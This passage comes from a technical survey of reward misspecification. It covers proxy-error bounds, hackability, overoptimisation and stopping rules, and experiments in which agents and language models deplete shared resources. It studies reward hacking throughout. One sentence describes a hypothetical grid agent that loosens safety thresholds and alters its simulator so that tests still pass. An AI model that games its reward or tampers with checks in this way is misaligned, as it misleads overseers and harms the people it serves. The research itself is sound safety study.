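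$$L = J_R(\pi^*_R) - J_R(\pi^*_{\tilde{R}}) \le \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof takes three steps.

1. Take the best policy for the true reward and score it by the proxy instead. Its return falls by at most $e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \dots = e/(1-\gamma)$.
2. Switch to the best policy for the proxy. The proxy return cannot fall.
3. Score this second policy by the true reward. The return falls by at most another $e/(1-\gamma)$.

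*The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) includes this bound as a lemma. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) obtains the same factor of two for an agent trained on an approximate model of its environment.

In the renewable stock model, the proxy leaves out a bonus of 2, so the two rewards differ by 0 or 2. Adding a constant 1 to the proxy does not change the agent's behaviour, and it makes the rewards differ by exactly 1 at every step, so $e = 1$.

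| Discount factor | Bound on the loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.93 | 28.6 | 27.8 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 14.4 |

At 0.93 the bound is almost exact. The agent loses 28.6 by forgoing the bonus at every step, and gains only 0.8 in proxy return by leaving 12.4 tonnes instead of 20. At 0.90 it gains 5.6 by emptying the sea, and the loss is smaller by that amount. In general, the bound is closest to the actual loss when an agent destroys something valuable for a trivial gain. The three-state trap is another example. With average reward, the bound is $2e$ per step. When the proxy reward in the intermediate state is 1.26, the bound is 2.26 and the agent loses 2.12.

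The bound can also be far too high, because it is calculated as if the largest error occurred at every step forever. In the newsletter example, the proxy reward is 51 too high for a single misleading issue and 0.5 too low for each honest one. After the best constant shift, the bound at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 5,150, but the charity loses only 100. Potential-based shaping is a more extreme case, since its bonuses can be arbitrarily large and the loss is still zero. The unlimited losses under a fixed budget do not contradict the bound, because $e$ grows in that case as the floor on the unmentioned attribute falls.

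### When the agent and its designers discount differently

The lemma assumes that the agent and the designers use the same discount factor. In the stock model, an agent trained with a discount factor of 0.90 lost about 200 in harvest, as valued by designers who discount at 0.99, even though the proxy included the harvest in full. If the designers cared only about the harvest, $e$ would be 0 and the formula would give a loss of zero, but they would still lose about 200.

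The simulation lemma, a more general result restated in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), can cover this case, but its bound is too high to be useful. The lemma allows for errors in the transition probabilities as well as in the reward. Discounting at 0.90 is equivalent to discounting at 0.99 in a world that ends with probability $1/11$ after each step. If we count those endings as an error in the transition probabilities, the lemma limits the loss to 180,000. The bound is this high because it allows for a return of 10,000, as if the agent could land 100 tonnes every year.

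### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

A small $e$ limits how far a proxy can mislead an agent. The hackability test of Skalse and colleagues is stricter, since a proxy fails if it ranks even two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Some incomplete proxies seem to pass. Suppose the owner of the household robot values cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally but rewards the robot only for the first two. If the robot's only decision is which rooms to clean, a choice that scores higher on the proxy than another is never worse for the owner.

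This changes once the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the bedroom earns 1 in both proxy and true reward. Cleaning all three rooms with probability 0.4, and none otherwise, earns an average of 0.8 in proxy reward and 1.2 in true reward. The policy with the higher proxy reward therefore has the lower true reward.

Skalse and colleagues' argument for policies of this kind works the same way for any two rewards. If the two never disagree, and neither rates all policies the same, then some policy is best for both and some policy is worst for both. Here these are cleaning everything and cleaning nothing. Choosing between them at random can give every expected return in between, depending on the probabilities, so any other policy has a mixture that matches it on the proxy and a mixture that matches it on the true reward. To match cleaning only the bedroom, the mixture must clean everything with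 probability 1/2 on the proxy and 1/3 on the true reward. A mixture with a probability between those, such as 0.4, is worse than cleaning only the bedroom on the proxy but better on the true reward. To avoid every such reversal, the two probabilities must be equal for every policy, and then the two rewards rank all policies identically.

For policies that depend only on the present state, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that the true and proxy returns are both linear in the visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two non-constant linear functions never disagree over even a small patch of policies that extends in every direction, they must rank all policies alike. Restricting attention to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid this result, because those sets contain such patches. A finite set contains no such patch, and if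 at least two of its policies have different visit counts, every true reward has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently.

None of this limits how much true reward can be lost. In the renewable stock model at $\gamma = 0.99$, emptying the sea at once has a proxy return of 100 and a true return of 100, while always leaving 95 tonnes has a proxy return of 52 and a true return of 252. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable. Yet the agent that maximises the proxy loses no true reward, because it chooses neither policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their definition also counts harmless reversals, in which a policy with a low proxy return has a high true return that the agent would never find. They suggest counting a reversal only if the true returns differ by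 more than some $\varepsilon$. The bound above gives such a tolerance, since a proxy within $e$ of the true reward cannot reverse two policies whose true returns differ by more than $2e/(1-\gamma)$.

### How far true reward falls during optimisation

Karwowski and colleagues measure what an agent loses by optimising for too long. They rescale both rewards so that the worst policy has a return of 0 and the best has 1. They raise the optimisation pressure step by step, by allowing less randomness in the agent's choices, and record the true return at each level. The *normalised drop height* is the highest true return recorded minus the true return at full optimisation.

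They drew pairs of random rewards and blended each pair in ten proportions to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. The environments were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, branching trees and random transition tables with up to 512 states. Across 30,400 data points, the drop height was positive in 19.3% of cases, as reported earlier. Short-sighted agents had less severe drops, whereas impatience makes the damage worse in the renewable stock model. This difference probably comes from the environments, since a random transition table rarely contains a stock that yields more if the agent waits.

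Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop with the same kind of geometry as the triangle of time shares. The coordinates are visit counts, and each reward sets a direction. They measure the distance between two rewards by the angle between their directions, after removing any part that cannot affect the ranking of policies. An angle of zero means the two rewards give the same ranking. Adding a constant or a shaping bonus to a reward can inflate $e$, but the angle between the original and modified rewards is still zero.

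An invented region in two dimensions shows how the angle produces a drop. Let the proxy be $x$ and the true reward $x + y$, which puts an angle of 45° between them. The agent starts at $(0,0)$ and must keep to

$$2x + y \le 2, \qquad x \ge -1, \qquad -2 \le y \le 1.$$

The agent first moves along the $x$ axis to $(1,0)$, and the true reward rises from 0 to 1. There it meets the first constraint, and any further increase in $x$ requires giving up twice as much $y$. In fixed-budget terms, the agent starts converting $y$ into $x$ at this point. It then slides along the edge to $(2,-2)$, where the proxy reaches 2 and the true reward is back at 0. After rescaling, the drop height is 0.22.

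Whether the slide does harm depends on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the true reward were $x + 0.4y$, an angle of about 22°, sliding along the edge would raise it from 1 to 1.2. Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule for designers who know the angle is at most $\theta$. Training should stop when the next stretch of the path would gain less proxy reward per unit of distance than $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's direction. That length is 1 in this example, so the threshold is $\sin\theta$. The first stretch gains 1 per unit and the second gains $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$. With $\theta = 45°$ the threshold is about 0.71, so the rule stops the agent at $(1,0)$. With $\theta = 22°$ it is about 0.37, so training continues.

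The rate of gain never increases along such a path, so once it falls below the threshold it stays there. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule selects the policy on the path with the highest guaranteed true return. They also derive a penalised objective that selects the policy with the highest guarantee among all policies. In their experiments, early stopping prevented every drop in true return.

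However, the rule lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. It loses reward because it guards against every true reward within the angle $\theta$, and most of these would have kept rising after it stopped. If the designers in the example allowed for 45° when the real angle was 22°, they would stop at 1 and miss the 1.2. If the real angle is larger than $\theta$, the agent may do as much damage as it would without the rule.

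### What a very capable agent would need to know

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how many bits of information about the designers' preferences a proxy must convey before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. In their model, the agent knows exactly how its environment works and maximises a proxy that scores only outcomes. An outcome can be an entire future history, and its true reward lies between −1 and 1.

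Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines. The *contemporary value* $V_0$ is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designers' preferences. Their example is a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and harms nobody. The *primordial value* $\bar{V}$ is the best expected true reward from maximising a reward function chosen with equally little information. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world into something nobody wants, so they expect $\bar{V}$ to be far below $V_0$. They choose a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two and call anything below it catastrophic.

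Theorem 1 states that a proxy which keeps the agent at or above the threshold must carry at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\; d\!\left(V^\dagger \,\Big\|\, \bar{V} + \tfrac{\bar{\sigma}}{2}\right)$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $\bar{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the true reward under a random goal. The attainability $p$ is the largest probability, for any single outcome, that a capable agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face. The function $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins:

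$$d(a \,\|\, b) = a \log_2 \frac{a}{b} + (1-a) \log_2 \frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

Marklund and colleagues work through a simple case that shows why the two factors multiply. Outcomes are sorted at random into $1/p$ groups, only one of which is attainable. The designers write the proxy without knowing which group that will be, and the agent then picks that group's highest-scoring outcome. For the agent to do well on average, the proxy must rank a good outcome first in many groups. Each group needs its own information, because knowing which outcomes are good in one group doesn't help identify good outcomes in another. The proxy therefore amounts to a contingency plan with about $1/p$ entries.

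With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2 = 0.001$, each entry needs about 4 bits. The total is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, if $p$ is one in a million, and 500 terabytes if $p$ is one in $10^{15}$. Whether safe proxies are impractical depends on how small $p$ is, so the theorem alone does not establish that they are.

Marklund and colleagues argue for very large totals with the example of a coding agent that maintains a company's software. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But describing one particular outcome takes far more information than picking out some safe one. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits are enough to pick out a safe one. The terabytes therefore overstate the first factor unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. The second factor may still be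 enormous, since an agent can rarely bring about one exact history of events.

### The assumptions behind the information bound

The theorem's most questionable assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. If they were, we could infer nothing from one good outcome about another that differs by a single fish. Real preferences have more structure. For example, the short rule "Never leave fewer than 20 tonnes" sorts every possible history of the fishery into acceptable and unacceptable.

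Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by dividing outcomes into known cells. The reward is constant within a cell and independent between cells, and $p$ becomes the attainability of a whole cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this need not help, because in a deterministic environment the outcomes in a cell might be attainable only together, which would leave $p$ as small as before. That is possible, but an agent generally has more ways to reach a larger cell. If the only cells were "the fish survive" and "the fish are gone", a capable manager could almost always reach whichever it chose, so $p$ would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits.

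The result therefore gives little reason to doubt that designers can protect a resource they know about. It is more relevant to resources nobody thought to list. Marklund and colleagues make a similar point, that designers can patch any failure they have identified but cannot list every failure in advance. In their example, an agent runs an energy grid and is scored on outages and simulation tests. The agent might loosen safety thresholds to reduce protective shutdowns and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

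Theorem 1 also assumes that the designers' preferences are independent of which outcomes are attainable. That is doubtful when the designers evolved in the environment that determines what is attainable. People, for example, need oxygen and live on a planet that has it.

The other major assumption is that the designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. In the example with groups, if the designers could wait until the agent knew which group was attainable, they would need only one entry in the plan, and the bound would fall from 4 million bits to 4 bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual learning of preferences as a remedy but leave its analysis to future work. They also note that developers often stop training early and deploy a system that no longer learns. Such a system doesn't explicitly maximise anything, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it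 would behave as if it did.

### When limited optimisation beats the baseline

Theorem 3 concerns an agent that optimises only weakly. The agent chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies to maximise

$$\lambda \times (\text{expected proxy reward}) - d(P \,\|\, P_0),$$

where $P_0$ spreads probability evenly over the best uninformed policies and $d$ now measures how far $P$ departs from it. The number $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designers can convey, some proxy and some $\lambda > 0$ give an expected true reward above $V_0$. The only condition is that some of the policies in $P_0$ may turn out better than others.

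The proof uses a proxy equal to a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent follows $P_0$. A slight increase in $\lambda$ shifts probability towards policies with high proxy reward, which have higher true reward on average, but hardly raises the probability of any policy that exploits the noise.

In an invented example, a fishery has 1,000 equally likely plans. Of these, 499 have a true reward of 0.6 and 500 have a true reward of 0.4, and the proxy scores all 999 correctly. The last plan empties the sea and has a true reward of −1 but a proxy reward of 1.

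| Optimisation pressure $\lambda$ | Chance of emptying the sea | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.498 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.530 |
| 10 | 8.8% | 0.438 |
| 20 | 85% | −0.768 |
| No limit | 100% | −1 |

Moderate pressure improves on the baseline by only 0.03 and makes the disaster about ten times as likely. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the gain will be large or safe. It also doesn't apply to every proxy, and designers who don't know the true reward would have to find a suitable $\lambda$ another way.

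### Deciding when a loss is a catastrophe

A policy can fall far short of the best one and still leave the designers better off than they were. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) therefore proposes two other reference levels. One is the *baseline value* $V^\varnothing$, the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent. Performance below the baseline is detrimental but not always catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it.

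The *orthogonal value* $V^\perp$ supplies the scale. It is the expected true return of a history that is unrelated to what people want. Formally, the history is independent of the true reward and comes from the probability distribution with the shortest description as a computer program. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

$$V \le V^\varnothing - \eta\,(V^\varnothing - V^\perp).$$

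The number $\eta$ is roughly the share of existing and expected benefits that the agent undoes. Marklund and colleagues illustrate it with a player of the computer game Minecraft who has spent a long time building a city. A program of 12 symbols can fill every cell of the world with a random block. The result almost certainly contains no city, but it also contains none of the structures the player would detest.

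They calculate a baseline value of 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0 for a grid of 48 by 48 squares, in which people start near a desirable square and keep moving towards it. The starting position contributes 4.1 of the baseline value, and expected progress contributes the other 3.7. An agent that only froze the position would therefore be 0.47-catastrophic without having destroyed anything. This may be reasonable if progress is worth that much, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic".

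The choice of reference level also matters in the renewable stock model. Suppose the designers use a discount factor of 0.99, and an agent trained with a factor of 0.90 empties the sea, earning a true return of 100.

| Reference level | True return | Shortfall of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Best available policy | 500 | 400 |
| No agent, and a crew that always leaves 80 tonnes | 378 | 278 |
| No agent and no fishing | 200 | 100 |
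| Worst available policy | 100 | 0 |

No policy does worse than emptying the sea at once, so by the last measure the agent does as badly as a saboteur would. If the designers also discounted at 0.90, emptying the sea would beat both versions of the baseline, since the crew's policy would be worth 54 and no fishing would be worth 20. The loss of 14.4 against the best policy would then be a missed gain rather than a loss against the baseline. The model has no orthogonal value, because that requires a probability distribution over what the owners might want.

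Marklund and colleagues object to each of the usual reference levels. Comparing an agent with the best policy cannot distinguish harm from a disappointing benefit. The worst policy represents deliberate malice, which is not the main concern about misspecified goals. Laidlaw and colleagues' base policy can be any policy the designers choose, and a single level gives no scale. A random policy is harmless in some environments and ruinous in others.

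Marklund and colleagues also reject a level they used in an early version of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the return of a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal. Its meaning depends on what such an agent would manage to do, which is hard to establish. The primordial value in Theorem 1 is a level of this kind, so the same objection applies. Orthogonal value avoids that problem but depends on the programming language. They believe that ordinary languages would all give similar verdicts, and they support this with an informal argument.

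### Losses that correction can and cannot undo

How much a loss matters also depends on whether anyone can still reverse it. Suppose the designers notice the problem after $n$ steps and take over with the best policy from then on. If the environment is deterministic, their loss is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \,(r^*_t - r_t) \;+\; \gamma^n \big[V(x^*_n) - V(x_n)\big],$$

where $r_t$ and $x_n$ are the true rewards and the state under the agent, and the stars mark what the best policy would have produced. $V(x)$ here is the highest discounted true return still available from state $x$. The first term is reward already missed. The second is damage to the state, which correction cannot undo.

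In the three-state trap, almost all the loss is in the first term. An agent stuck in the intermediate state for 100 steps loses about 212 in undiscounted true reward, and the loss stops once someone corrects the agent. In the emptied sea, the loss is in the value of the state left behind. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent that lands all 100 tonnes in the first step is about 43 ahead of the best policy on reward so far, but the state it leaves is worth about 443 less. Intervening after that step recovers nothing, and an evaluator who looked only at the rewards to date would see an improvement.

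The bound $2e/(1-\gamma)$ covers both kinds of loss but does not separate them or account for a correction. The definition of hackability does not distinguish them either. Karwowski and colleagues score every policy from the same starting conditions, so restoring an earlier policy also restores its return. This holds in a simulator that resets, but in a real fishery their stopping rule would have to end optimisation before the agent tried any policy that wiped out the fish.

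*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* counts a permanent loss through the reward for the whole outcome, but it keeps the proxy fixed, so its theorems don't treat a loss as less serious if someone could have reversed it. Theorem 3 also compares averages for a single choice. If the fishery in the last example drew a new plan every year at $\lambda = 5$, the chance of emptying the sea at least once in a century would be about 66%, compared with 10% at the baseline. Once the sea was empty, there would be no more good years to raise the average.

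The definition of $\eta$-catastrophic performance accounts for how long a loss lasts, because both of its levels are returns over the whole future. Suppose the baseline reward is constant and the orthogonal value is zero. At a discount factor of 0.99, losing all reward for ten steps and then recovering fully is 0.096-catastrophic, while losing it permanently is 1-catastrophic. At 0.90, the same ten-step loss is 0.65-catastrophic, so designers who discount this heavily would rate this temporary loss nearly two thirds as bad as a permanent one.

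## Experiments with learning agents and language models

An agent may empty a stock because it follows a wrong proxy, but also because it discounts the future too heavily, competes with other agents or miscalculates. A different change to the experiment should preserve the stock in each case.

| Cause | Change that should save the stock |
|---|---|
| Wrong proxy | Reward the agent for what the proxy leaves out |
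| Short-sightedness | Give later rewards more weight |
| Rivalry | Put one agent in charge of the whole stock |
| Error of reasoning | Supply the missing fact or calculation |

Unlike an agent that makes a reasoning error, an agent misled by a proxy scores well on its own reward.

### Misspecified rewards and more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic study of how reward hacking changes as agents become more capable. They wrote nine misspecified proxies for four simulated environments: highway traffic with some self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, then scored them on the true reward. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times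 as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Stock that can run down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | None |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly | None |
| Traffic | Counts speed instead of commuting time | Yes, suddenly | None |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes, suddenly | None |
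| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No | None |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly | None |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | Fuel |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | Fuel |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes, but not suddenly | None |

One of the sudden drops occurs where a slip road joins a highway. The proxy is the average speed of all cars, while the designers want short commutes. The self-driving car merges when controlled by a small network, slowing the others a little, but stops on the slip road when the network is larger. Average speed rises because the many cars on the highway no longer have to brake, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrive. In the COVID pair, larger networks impose restrictions before many people are visibly ill. This keeps both hospital use and average restrictions low, but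 it could provoke public unrest, which the proxy does not measure.

Other ways of making an agent more capable had similar effects. In Riverraid, with a proxy reward that undervalues smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it. Finer control over a car's acceleration lowered the true reward in traffic, and more COVID testing lowered the true reward slightly in its experiment. The proxy reward stayed about the same in both of these cases, so a designer who watched only the proxy would have seen no warning.

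Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy. It was positive in most cases, even for agents whose true reward had fallen, so the proxies were not obviously bad. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they report performed close to chance on at least one task.

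The agent cannot earn proxy reward by using up a stock in any of the nine pairs. The stopped car takes up its passengers' time, as in the three-state trap, but the loss stops growing once the car moves. Political cost is a term in the true reward, not a reserve of goodwill that could run out. The plane in Riverraid burns fuel, but it crashes when the tank is empty, so an agent rewarded for staying alive has a reason to avoid running out.

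The insulin pair comes closest to conversion. Its true reward is the expected cost of insulin and emergency visits to a patient who is short of money. Larger networks give more insulin, which lowers the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. At \$1,350 for an emergency visit and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin, the treatment still costs more overall. In effect, the agent spends the patient's money to reduce risk, but money enters the calculation only as a cost, and the patient never runs out of it. Whether this counts as misalignment also depends on the patient, since one who cared only about health would regard the proxy as the true reward.

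When the true reward fell in these experiments, a wrong proxy was probably the cause, because the more capable agents generally earned at least as much proxy reward as the weaker ones. The results also suggest that testing a weak agent can miss a failure that appears abruptly in a stronger one, but they are not direct evidence about resource depletion.

### Groups that share a stock

When a resource is open to all, an agent can have a reason to take too much of it even if its reward is correct. Perolat and colleagues studied this in 2017 with reinforcement learners that gathered apples from a shared orchard. As the learners became more skilled, they stripped the orchard. They did better later, after they learned to drive rivals away. Competition between the learners explains this result better than a misspecified reward does.

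*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) puts language models in a similar position with a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of a model play fishermen who share a lake holding 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes, but if fewer than 5 tonnes remain, the stock collapses permanently. A run lasts at most twelve months. Each agent's reward is its own catch, and the researchers worded the instructions to encourage neither greed nor cooperation. Two other versions use the same mathematics but replace the lake with a pasture and a polluted river.

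The group can catch 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, which is 10 tonnes per agent. Over a year, each agent gets 120 tonnes this way, compared with 20 tonnes if the group empties the lake at once. The table averages 15 runs per model, five in each version.

| Model | Runs lasting 12 months | Average months survived | Average catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
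| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

The reward omits the survival of the fish, but this doesn't explain the collapses. Each tonne left in the lake becomes two, so by the slope condition for renewable stocks, a sole owner rewarded only for its catch would conserve the fish at any discount factor above 0.5. Agents that share the lake must be more patient to conserve it. If the other four agents take 10 tonnes each for as long as the lake stays full, the fifth can take 10 every month or take all 60 remaining tonnes at once. Restraint yields more if $10/(1-\gamma) > 60$, which requires a discount factor above about 0.83. But if the fifth agent expects the others to empty the lake this month, it gains nothing from restraint. A collapse could therefore result from short-sightedness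 or rivalry as well as from error.

Piatti and colleagues ran several further tests that help separate these causes. When they asked models to choose a catch without group discussion, even the best model chose a sustainable amount only 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also sustained the lake's fish stock for longer. The relationship was strong ($R^2 = 0.92$), but more capable models may simply be better at both tasks.

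Another test added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a specified amount. This is called universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" The lake and the reward stayed the same, but groups survived four months longer on average. This suggests that many agents had failed to work out the sustainable catch. But the sentence also gave every agent the same figure to agree on, so part of the gain may have come from better coordination.

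Coordination does matter, since the four best models overused the resource by 22% more when the researchers removed the discussions. A group can also ruin its lake with the first catch, which comes before any discussion.

In another test, four copies of GPT-4o fished for three months before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch per agent fell from 66.0 to 34.8 tonnes. But the drop in survival amounts to only three runs in 15, which could easily be chance. The newcomer also hadn't seen the group's earlier months, so its instructions were not the only change. In one run, it caught a lot at first, then cut its catch after the others objected.

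### Replications of GovSim

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model and found the same pattern. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o sustained the fish population for all twelve months, while GPT-3.5 and the Llama and Mistral models exhausted it within two. Of the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded and GPT-4o-mini exhausted the fish in the first month. With the universalization sentence added, GPT-4o-mini lasted the full year and caught the maximum of 120 tonnes per agent.

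GPT-4o-mini's failure looks more like a mistake than like greed. In every run, each agent caught exactly 20 tonnes in total, a fifth of all the fish in the lake. Dividing the fish equally is fair, but the agents needed to divide only the monthly growth. Although agents that each tried to take everything could also end up with equal shares, a GPT-4o-mini agent in a mixed group, where more fish were available, reported taking 20 tonnes and readily agreed to take 10 in future.

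The replication also tested different mixtures of models. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent kept the fish from running out all year. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, a third of the runs lasted the year, and with a majority of GPT-4o-mini agents, none did. Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can lead weaker ones towards restraint. The weaker agents cut their catches after talking, but the effect isn't reliable, because groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average.

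The wording of the task made a large difference. Curvo and colleagues wrote a version with the same mathematics as the fishery, in which housemates must remove trash before it makes their home unliveable. Eight of eleven models succeeded in every run, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishery. The researchers suggest this is due to loss aversion: people, and perhaps models trained on their writing, try harder to avoid a loss than to obtain a gain. A simpler possibility is that some models tend to name large amounts, which would empty the lake in one version and clean the house in the other. Either way, a model that empties the lake doesn't necessarily have a general tendency to exhaust resources.

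The successful groups still left fish uncaught in the last month. GPT-4-turbo agents caught 120 tonnes each, or 10 a month for all twelve months. A perfectly selfish group that knew the end date would have taken all 100 tonnes in month twelve and caught 130 each in total. So the agents either did not expect the game to end then or did not plan for it.

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same fishery with groups of three and five agents, running GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. It varies the relations between the agents and the shape of the network linking them, with five runs per condition. All agents in a group use the same model, so that differences in ability don't obscure the effect of the relations. The experiment therefore provides evidence about rivalry and cooperation, not about the choice of proxy. Its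 models date from 2024 and 2025, and the original GovSim models are older, so the low survival rates above may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

### A single agent over many steps

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on several tasks in which a single agent has the resource to itself, so competition cannot explain any failure. Each model completed ten trials of 100 steps on each task. In the sustainability task, the agent harvests potatoes from a field and receives a reward for each harvest. The agent is told that potatoes regrow faster when more remain, that none will grow if it takes them all, and that the field can hold only a limited number. It is also asked to avoid large swings in consumption.

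Neither model emptied the field. One harvested enough to slow the regrowth, and the other let the field fill up and then took too little. In one logged trial, GPT-4o mini varied its harvest between two, three and four potatoes per step while the field held 20. The field was full again even after a harvest of four, so the smaller harvests earned less reward without benefiting the field. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published examples to illustrate the failures rather than to compare the models, and their paper gives no failure rate for either.

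The failures were much worse in a task where the agent had to keep two quantities near their targets. The quantities drifted at random, and the agent could add to either from an unlimited supply. The reward fell if a quantity went too far above or below its target. Both models managed a single quantity well, but with two they often pushed one far too high. In one trial, GPT-4o mini had pushed the second quantity about 300 above its target by step 30, then added another 15 units, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target.

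In a third task, the agent can harvest at most ten units per step, split between two objectives, and the more it has already collected for an objective, the less reward the next unit brings. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested for both objectives at first, gradually shifted towards the first, and from step 11 harvested nothing for the second. It finished with 1,076 units for one and 154 for the other, when an even split would have given about 615 each. An explicit hint that balance was beneficial helped a good deal, but GPT-4o mini still finished one trial with 125 units for one objective and 1,105 for the other.

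The reward counted both objectives, yet this outcome looks just like the result of a proxy that omits one. The agents did badly by their own reward and often did better with a hint, which suggests an error of reasoning or some other fault in how the models behave over long tasks. An observer therefore can't conclude from behaviour alone that the reward left something out.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose believe that the models have an underlying bias towards maximising a single objective without limit. They also suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions, which they call self-imitation drift. Self-imitation drift seems to fit more of the results, because copying could produce needless caution and pointless alternation as well as runaway growth. The experiments don't test either explanation, and the researchers ask whether the failures come from limited ability, training or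 something else.

*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same experiments, collects related work on agents with money to lose. One example is Vending-Bench, by Backlund and Petersson, in which a language model runs a vending machine over a long period, managing stock, orders, prices and a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into repetitive loops from which they rarely recovered. These breakdowns did not coincide with the model's context window filling up, so a simple lack of memory doesn't explain them.

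The post also cites slot-machine experiments by Lee and colleagues, in which language models went bankrupt substantially more often when they could choose their own bets and targets. Lee and colleagues report that the models showed gambling fallacies and tried to win back losses. In both this study and Vending-Bench, the scarce resource is money, and running out of it lowers the agent's own score, so the failures look like errors rather than successful optimisation of a bad proxy.

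### True reward as optimisation grows

None of these experiments with language models measures what happens to the true reward as an agent optimises a learned proxy harder. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures this for single answers to prompts. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stands in for the true reward. As proxies, the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the large model would prefer. They varied the number of comparisons used to train each proxy from 600 to 300,000.

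They then used 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. In *best-of-N* selection, an agent considers $N$ answers and submits the one with the highest proxy reward, so a larger $N$ means stronger optimisation. The usual measure of this pressure is

$$K_N = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is 0 for a single answer and about 8.0 for all 8,192. For each proxy, the researchers found the $N$ with the highest average true reward and recorded how far this peak exceeded the true reward of an answer chosen at random.

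The peak rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, would raise it by only about 40%. Across the three proxy sizes and two optimisation methods, with and without noise in the comparisons, this curve explained 94.7% to 99.2% of the variation in the peak.

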